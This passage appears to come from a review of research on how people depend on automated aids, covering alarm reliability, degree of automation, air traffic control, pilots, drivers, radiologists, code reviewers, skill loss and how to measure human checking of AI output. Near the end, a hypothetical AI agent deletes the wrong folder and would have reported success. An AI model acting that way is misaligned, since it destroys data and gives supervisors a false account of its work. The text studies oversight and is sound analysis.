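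Even for a particular aid, it can be hard to tell whether reliability is above or below a threshold. The FAA commissioned its analysis to judge Conflict Probe, software that warns air traffic controllers up to 20 minutes before two aircraft may come too close. Controllers generally thought that it raised too many false alerts. Rein and colleagues found that its reliability was above 72%, the top of their confidence interval, if they credited it for staying silent about a large set of aircraft pairs that never came into conflict. With no credit for correct silence, its reliability fell below 39%, the bottom of the interval, although the software and its effect on controllers were the same. They concluded that controllers would have to say which pairs were close enough to count.

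### Do people stop following an aid at the right point?

Schuler combined 22 experiments in which people did an aided task alongside another one, and looked at how often they followed the aid blindly or checked it against the raw information. People followed alerts blindly more often, and checked them less, when a larger share of the alerts was correct. The two trend lines crossed where about 70% of alerts were correct. When the aid gave no alert, the lines crossed where its silence was correct about 60% of the time.

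Schuler notes that these figures are close to the 70% from Wickens and Dixon, and suggests that people are checking appropriately. The similarity is weak support for this because Wickens and Dixon measured the reliability of the whole aid, while Schuler's figures are for alerts and silences separately. If faults are rare, an aid can be right nearly all the time even when most of its alerts are false. The data on checking also come from only three articles for alerts and two for silence. The crossing point shows only where checking becomes more common than blind following, not where it becomes worthwhile.

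Yang proposed a rule for when checking is worthwhile, which Schuler describes. In a simple version, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 point, and checking always reveals the truth but costs half a point. If a proportion *p* of alerts is correct, the three options earn, on average:

| Response to an alert | Average points |
|---|---|
| Follow it without checking | 2*p* − 1 |
| Check it | 0.5 |
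| Ignore it | 1 − 2*p* |

An operator should therefore follow alerts blindly if more than 75% are correct, ignore them if fewer than 25% are, and check them in between. If each check means losing 1 point on other work, checking earns nothing on average, and the operator should follow alerts when more than half are correct and otherwise ignore them. Blindly following alerts when 60% are correct is a mistake in the first case but not in the second.

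### Does more automation make failures worse?

Aids differ in how much of the work they do, as well as in how reliable they are. Researchers call this the degree of automation. A simple alarm might only report that a fault has occurred, while a more extensive aid diagnoses the fault, recommends a repair or carries it out. The work moves from gathering information to analysing it, choosing an action and acting. The degree of automation rises when automation takes over later stages, or when it does more within a stage, for example by recommending one action instead of listing several.

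Many researchers expect a higher degree of automation to help more when it works and hurt more when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In the formula, both *B* and *C* increase. For example, a diagnostic aid might save 4 seconds when it works and lose 6 when it fails, while an aid that also carries out the repair might save 8 and lose 24.

| Reliability | Average saving, diagnosis only | Average saving, diagnosis and repair |
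|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.0 seconds | −8.0 seconds |
| 70% | 1.0 seconds | −1.6 seconds |
| 90% | 3.0 seconds | 4.8 seconds |

Here the operator should work by hand if the aids are less than 60% reliable, use the diagnostic aid between 60% and about 82%, and use the more extensive aid above that.

Two experiments summarised by Manzey and colleagues support the idea in cases where the advice is wrong. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested pilots dealing with ice on the wings or tail of a simulated aircraft. One aid identified where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. Pilots did better with either aid than without one when it was right, but worse when it was wrong. They often followed wrong advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The gap in performance between right and wrong advice was larger with the aid that recommended actions. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman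 (2007) found that wrong advice in a military command task made decisions less accurate than unaided ones, and that the loss was greatest when the aid recommended a single best decision.

Manzey and colleagues did not find this in their own experiment with the life-support system. Students followed a wrong diagnosis about as readily when their aid only diagnosed faults as when it also planned and carried out the repair. This may be because the error was in the diagnosis, which all three aids gave.

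When automation stops working altogether, operators have to take over a task they have not been doing. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments tested whether this gets harder with more automation, using Kendall's tau, a measure of how consistently two rankings agree that runs from −1 to +1. More automation was associated with better performance while the automation worked (an average correlation of +0.51 across 16 experiments) and with worse manual performance after it broke down (−0.34 across nine experiments). Both averages differed significantly from zero in the predicted direction, though three of the nine experiments found no relationship between the degree of automation and performance after a breakdown.

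The pattern was much stronger, with correlations of +0.68 and −0.90, in the six experiments that compared aids that only analyse information with aids that also choose an action. This has led to the advice that operators should keep some part in choosing actions if they may have to take over.

The −0.90 appears to rest on only two of the six experiments. Both came from Manzey's group in Berlin, and one was the life-support study, where the loss after a breakdown was small. Tau also measures only rank order, so a value of −1 means that every step up in automation made performance worse, whether by one second or one minute. The meta-analysis therefore provides fairly good evidence about the direction of the effect, but almost none about whether *C* grows faster than *B*.

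Lorenz and colleagues (2002), however, found that people recovered better from a complete failure if their aid had carried out repairs automatically unless they vetoed them. These people had spent longer checking the aid's diagnoses, perhaps because they had a fixed interval in which to veto. Manzey and colleagues consider the result hard to interpret because time pressure differed between the conditions and practice had a strong effect.

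Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning raised a broader challenge when they did not find the expected trade-off among licensed operators working in a realistic simulation of a nuclear control room. They argued that findings from simpler laboratory tasks may not apply to complex work. Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test, partly because it did not measure routine performance and may have had too few participants to detect the effect. Even if they are right, the size of the effect in a real control room is unknown, because most of the evidence for it comes from students doing unfamiliar tasks.

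### People who gain too little from a good aid

An aid that is nearly always right should do more than avoid harm. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017), participants judged whether speckled images contained more blue or more orange. The task was hard because the dominant colour covered only about 52% of an image. Participants worked partly alone and partly with an aid that they knew was right 93% of the time. They saw the aid's answer before each image and learned after each trial whether they had been right. They had no other task.

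In the first of three experiments, participants were right about 84% of the time alone and 90% with the aid. The aid clearly helped, but participants would have reached 93% by copying its answer every time. The other two experiments gave similar results, although in the third, the evidence that participants did worse than they would have by copying the aid narrowly missed the researchers' criterion. That experiment also awarded points for right answers and deducted them for wrong ones, which made little difference.

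Participants could in principle have done better than the aid, because they and the aid made their errors independently. Signal detection theory measures the ability to tell two things apart by a number called *d′* (unrelated to Cohen's *d*), which is 0 for guessing and larger for better performance. The best possible combination of two independent judges has

*d′ together = √(d′ person² + d′ aid²)*

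The aid's *d′* was 3 and a typical participant's was about 2, so together they could have reached 3.6, or about 96% correct. Reaching that level requires the aid to show how strong its evidence is, which it did in the first and third experiments. Participants seem to have made little use of this, since they did just as well in the second experiment, where the aid only named a colour. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a thesis on the same kind of task, describes further attempts with confidence ratings, likelihood ratios and verbal descriptions, all of which left performance well short of the best possible.

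Participants were about as accurate as probability matching would have made them, but they probably weren't using that strategy, because their answers leaned towards the aid's much less than it would produce. They seem to have given their own impression too much weight. People don't treat every partner this way. *Benchmarking* (McCarley, 2020) reports that pairs of people combined their judgements much more efficiently than a person and an aid did.

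In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley (2021) found that aids that were right 85% or 96% of the time improved performance, but one that was right 60% of the time did not. Yet people came closest to the best performance possible with their aid when it was the least reliable one, and fell further short as the aid improved. This is because, by the formula, someone who is right 84% of the time alone could reach only about 85% by making the best use of a 60% aid, so ignoring it loses almost nothing. With a 96% aid, the same person could reach about 98%, so ignoring it loses up to 14 points.

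The same person can lose accuracy when an aid fails and still use it too little, so these results are compatible with the evidence that people depend on aids too much. The table gives an invented breakdown that roughly matches the averages from the 2017 work.

| | Aid right (93% of images) | Aid wrong (7% of images) | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 84% correct | 84% correct | 84% correct |
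| Uses the aid in part | 92% correct | 60% correct | 90% correct |
| Always follows the aid | 100% correct | 0% correct | 93% correct |

The person who partly relies on the aid has a dependence cost of 24 points. The person who always follows it has a cost of 84 points but is right more often overall. A trainer who looked only at the images the aid got wrong would tell both to depend on it less. Following that advice would make both less accurate unless they could also learn which of the aid's answers to doubt.

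## Do professionals and users of AI aids show the same costs?

Most participants in these experiments were students who had just learned the task. Professionals have practised their tasks for years, so they may notice faults that a student would miss. But they have also spent years with equipment that almost never fails, which gives them more reason to stop checking it.

### Air traffic controllers

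The best evidence about professionals comes from Metzger and Parasuraman's *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005). They tested experienced controllers in a simulation of Free Flight, a proposed system in which pilots and controllers would share decisions. An aid pointed out conflicts between aircraft. In the first experiment, the aid was reliable, improved the controllers' performance and reduced their workload.

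In the second experiment, the controllers faced the same conflict by hand and with an imperfect aid that failed to point it out. Fewer of them detected it with the aid, which is a dependence cost in the strict sense. Eye-tracking showed that the controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar less with the aid than without it. The misses were therefore associated with reduced checking, a link that the simulated drone flights could not establish. But the result comes from a single conflict, so it is much better evidence that the cost exists than of how large it is.

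Other results from controllers look more favourable to automation. In the studies that Rein and colleagues combined, certified controllers did moderately better with an aid that caught every conflict but raised false alarms (*d* = 0.49) than with no aid. With an aid that missed a third of conflicts, they did about as well as without one. These figures cover overall performance, so controllers using the second aid may still have done worse on the conflicts it missed and made up for this elsewhere.

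Controllers can also miss conflicts when the automation has not failed. In *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014) tried to explain why aircraft had come too close together in Swedish airspace in 2011 and 2012 although the conflict detection tool had worked as designed. They suggest that controllers who spend time examining the tool's potential conflicts have less time to look for conflicts themselves. These controllers may be checking the tool's output very carefully. Incident records can't show whether the same controllers would have done better without the tool.

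Real shifts are also longer than most experiments. They regularly exceed six hours, according to *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk*, a review of research on controllers' attention. Unaided monitoring gets worse over time too, so a long shift could make the harm from dependence either larger or smaller.

### Pilots

Pilots also appear to miss more faults with automation, though perhaps not as many as students do. Gawron (2019), in *Is Something Wrong?*, summarises a study in which people did tracking and fuel management by hand while watching for engine faults. Participants detected 70% of the faults without automation and less than 40% with it, while pilots with automation detected less than 60%. If pilots would also have detected 70% without automation, their detection rate fell by more than 10 percentage points. They may well have detected more than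 70%, which would make the drop larger. Singh and colleagues (1998) and Galster and Parasuraman (2001) also reported complacency among pilots who had automation to monitor their engines.

Professional knowledge doesn't always keep pilots from acting on a false alert either. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulator study in which a cockpit display falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of fire were available. Nearly all of them shut down an engine, although they said in a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

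That study reports no unaided group, but another study in the same article includes a group closer to an unaided baseline. In that study, 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the aircraft's condition automatically. If the shutdown was a mistake, the automatic equipment raised the error rate by 50 percentage points.

An older experiment found the opposite. Ephrath and Curry (1977) had 15 professional pilots land a simulated aircraft in zero visibility. The automation controlled the aircraft's lateral movement, its longitudinal movement, both or neither, and failures could occur on either axis. According to Gawron, pilots took longer to detect failures on an axis they were flying by hand, and all the failures they missed were on hand-flown axes.

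Wickens and Kessel repeatedly found that people detected failures faster and more accurately when they controlled a system by hand, but their participants were tracking a moving target, not landing an aircraft. They thought this was because people could feel a failure through the joystick. However, removing the joystick's resistance did not make detection worse, which is evidence against at least the simplest version of that explanation.

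William Rouse suggested in 1981 that controlling a system helps people detect failures if it gives them useful cues and leaves them enough attention to notice those cues. Landing by hand in zero visibility may take so much attention that a pilot using automation detects failures better. This would explain both sets of results, but the experiments differed in many other ways, including who took part. Rouse's suggestion also implies that a dependence cost can be negative when the manual task is hard enough.

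### Warned takeovers and silent failures

A warning alerts the driver to the failure, so the time until the driver acts covers looking up, understanding the situation and moving to the controls. When automation fails silently, the driver also has to notice that something is wrong. A fast takeover in a test with warnings is therefore very weak evidence of how often drivers would catch a silent failure.

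Autopilot studies show that a warning can help pilots notice failures. Vreuls and colleagues (1968) introduced failures while pilots were making simulated final approaches. Gawron reports that pilots missed 39 of 216 passive failures (18%), in which the autopilot stopped controlling the aircraft, and five of 216 slow drifts (2%), in which it steered the aircraft gradually off course. Without a caution light, pilots took an average of 15.7 seconds to detect a passive failure and 7.2 seconds to detect a slow drift. Pilots missed fewer failures when they had a caution light.

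The size of the disturbance also matters. In a later study by Beringer and Harris, 24 pilots took between 1.1 and 4.9 seconds to respond when the autopilot suddenly rolled the aircraft, but up to 74 seconds when it slowly changed the pitch. Neither autopilot study gives a dependence cost, because a pilot flying by hand has no autopilot to fail. The nearest baseline would be how long a pilot flying by hand takes to notice the same deviation when something else, such as wind, causes it.

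Drivers often fail to respond to silent failures. De Waard and colleagues (1999) found that half of the drivers in a simulated automated highway did not retake control after the automation failed. The drivers had very little to do, and they rated their mental effort at an average of 12 on a scale from 0 to 150, compared with 37 for manual driving. To estimate how much dependence on the automation contributed to the missed takeovers, researchers would also need to know how many drivers fail to respond to the same hazard when driving manually.

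By contrast, *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation* (de Winter, Stanton and colleagues, 2016) included manual driving in both of its experiments. The researchers tested 24 people in one simulator and 27 in another, mostly students from the University of Southampton. Each person drove four short sessions with different amounts of automation, including one by hand and one in which the car controlled both speed and steering. Drivers needed to step in about once every three minutes.

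When the event was easy to see, drivers responded about as quickly with full automation as by hand, or more quickly:

| Event | Manual driving | Full automation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian walks towards the road | 3.74 s | 3.83 s | +0.09 s |
| Stop sign appears on the screen | 0.93 s | 0.87 s | −0.06 s |
| Car in front brakes suddenly | 1.53 s | 1.01 s | −0.52 s |

The times run from the start of the event to the driver's first press of the brake. No driver hit the pedestrian in either condition. The pedestrian was no threat until reaching the road, and drivers probably waited to see whether they had to brake, so the slow times for the pedestrian don't mean that drivers were inattentive.

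The automation also failed at two junctions. It slowed the car to 11 km/h as it approached a red light, then switched off without warning 12 to 20 metres before the junction. Unless the driver braked, the car rolled through the light. Eight of the 24 drivers with full automation ran a red light, and so did ten of the 24 with a version that controlled the car only around junctions.

In the manual session, four drivers ran at least one red light, but each driver faced nine red lights, whereas the automation failed at only two. If each of the four ran one light, the rate was 4 in 216, or about 2%. Drivers with full automation ran at least 8 of 48, or 17%. The difference of about 15 points is a rough estimate of the dependence cost, partly because drivers could not override the automation and had no indication of whether it was on. Some may have seen the red light and believed the car was still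 braking for it.

Response times alone would not have shown that drivers crashed more often with adaptive cruise control, which automates only the car's speed and its distance from the car in front. In one session, drivers using it braked 1.29 seconds after the car in front did, which was faster than in manual driving, but five of the 27 crashed with cruise control and none crashed driving manually. The cruise control kept an average gap of 23 metres, whereas people driving manually had chosen an average of 40, which let them safely brake later. Full automation kept a gap of 21 metres and nobody crashed, but those drivers braked 0.28 seconds sooner than the ones with cruise control, and a car at 50 km/h travels almost 4 metres in that time.

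The drivers in these two experiments knew the automation could fail and had frequent reminders. De Winter and colleagues contrast their results with earlier studies of rare failures, in which drivers responded much later than in manual driving, especially if a second task took their eyes off the road. In one of those studies, every driver left the road when the automation failed just before a curve while they were using an in-car display. A warning can't help in every such case, because a car can't warn its driver about a pedestrian its sensors have not detected.

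### Doctors and programmers

Computer-aided detection marks suspicious areas on a medical image, much like an alarm on a gauge, and a doctor who sees no mark may take this as evidence that nothing is there. Alberdi and colleagues (2004) tested specialists who read mammograms (X-rays used to screen for breast cancer). Of the cancers that the aid had left unmarked, readers without the aid detected 46% and readers with it detected 21%. The dependence cost was 25 percentage points, more than half of the unaided detection rate.

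The 46% shows why the baseline is necessary. Cancers that an aid misses tend to be hard for people to see too. An aided miss rate of 79% therefore looks like extreme dependence, even though most of those misses would have happened without the aid. The baseline matters less in gauge experiments, because the researchers choose which faults the alarm will miss.

If an aid marks 90% of cancers and lowers detection of the other 10% by 25 percentage points, it must raise detection of the marked ones by about 2.8 points to keep overall detection the same.

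Newer systems can have similar effects. Bernstein and colleagues (2023) had six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, once without help and three times with results that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the results wrong. When the AI wrongly reported nothing suspicious, the radiologists missed 33.0% of the abnormal cases, compared with 2.7% of the same cases unaided. The miss rate was 20.7% when the AI also outlined the suspicious regions it reported. But only four cases had this kind of error, and the unaided session always came first, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain.

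Experience seems to reduce the errors caused by wrong advice but not eliminate them. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the least and most experienced groups both gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. The experiment had no unaided condition, so some of the drop comes from losing good advice, and the mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder.

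The same limitation applies to an experiment with a language model. Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 44 physicians in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, to receive either correct advice on six written cases or advice with deliberate errors in three of them. Diagnostic scores averaged 85% with the correct advice and 73% with the partly wrong advice. This is good evidence that the errors lowered even trained users' scores. The experiment can't show whether the physicians given wrong advice did worse than they would have alone, and averaging over all six cases dilutes any effect on the three with errors.

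Tufano and colleagues (2025) did include unaided work in an experiment on code review, in which programmers check code for problems before a team uses it. Of 29 experienced reviewers, some started from a review written by a language model and others worked by hand. Those who started from the AI's review concentrated on the code it had flagged. They found more minor problems than the unaided reviewers but no more serious ones, and they did not save time. Estimating the dependence cost would require comparing the two groups only on the problems that the AI had missed.

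### Loss of skill

People may also lose skill at a task because an aid has done part of it for a long time. They will then do badly even with full attention, and need practice to improve. This differs from failing to monitor a working aid, since an operator who has stopped looking at the gauges may still read them perfectly when asked to, and could improve at once by looking more often. To measure lost skill, researchers have to remove the aid and tell people that it is gone.

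The clearest recent example comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied examinations done without AI at four centres in Poland, before and after the centres introduced AI to highlight possible growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before and 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

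Loss of skill is a plausible explanation, but the study was observational, so the patients or working conditions may have changed. Doctors using AI in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the rate before the centres introduced AI. If the AI helps at all, this suggests that either the doctors' own contribution had fallen considerably or there were fewer adenomas to find. The centres also performed many more examinations in the later period, which may have left doctors more rushed or tired. A comparison with similar centres that never introduced AI would help rule out these other explanations.

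How people use an aid may affect what they learn from it. Kerstholt and Passenier (2000) gave 30 maritime students one of two systems for diagnosing faults on a ship. One made the student enter values from the affected equipment, while the other diagnosed the fault automatically. Both gave the same advice, but students with the automatic system took more incorrect actions. After the researchers removed both systems, students who had entered values themselves solved problems in a more structured way. The students were still learning, so the automatic system may have kept them from acquiring a skill rather than eroding one they had.

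A related problem is that a single test of working pilots can't show whether automation caused a poor result. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study in which airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres in an advanced simulator, including a missed approach and an engine failure during take-off. They had no automatic throttle, flight computer or flight director (a display that shows the pilot which way to steer). Such a test shows whether pilots can still fly by hand to a given standard. To identify automation as the cause of a poor result, researchers would also need an earlier test of the same pilots or a comparison with similar pilots who fly by hand more often.

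### What is different about AI output?

Researchers can study AI aids with the same basic method they used for gauges. They can compare how often people catch an AI's errors with how well people do without the AI, and they can separate its omissions from its false claims. An AI review that misses a bug is like an alarm that fails to sound, and one that reports a nonexistent bug is like a false alarm.

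Response time is harder to measure when people check AI-written documents than when they monitor gauges. A gauge fault starts at a definite moment, so researchers can measure how long the operator takes to report it. An error in an AI-written document is there from the beginning. Readers who find it after 20 minutes may have spent 19 minutes on earlier pages and noticed it as soon as they reached it, or they may have read the sentence early on and only later realised that it was wrong. A record of which passage was on the screen would help separate these cases. Without one, the proportion of errors that people catch before they accept the document is more informative than the time they take.

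An AI agent, which carries out a series of actions by itself, leaves a record of times, but the failure may have several starting points. Suppose an agent selects the wrong folder at 10:02, deletes it at 10:07 and would have reported success at 10:15, but its supervisor stops it at 10:09. The supervisor was seven minutes late, two minutes late or six minutes early, depending on which event counts as the start of the failure. A supervisor could prevent the deletion only in the five minutes between 10:02 and 10:07, and one who sees nothing until the final report has no chance to do so.

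Checking AI output can also take far longer than glancing at a gauge. Suppose it takes an hour to check an AI's summary of a long contract against the original, and the summary has a 5% chance of containing an error that would take ten hours to fix. The check would save half an hour on average, less than the hour it takes, so a careful lawyer might reasonably skip it.

The manual baseline is less obvious when an AI produces the work instead of monitoring it, because a programmer without AI would write different code with different bugs. Suppose an AI's code contains six serious bugs and the programmers who review it catch three, while programmers who believe a colleague wrote the same code catch five. Believing that the code came from an AI has lowered detection by 33 percentage points, which is the comparison a researcher needs to study how people check AI output. A team deciding whether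 to use the AI needs to compare the three bugs left after review with the number that programmers leave in their own code when they work alone. If that number is four, the AI-written code ends up with one fewer serious bug.
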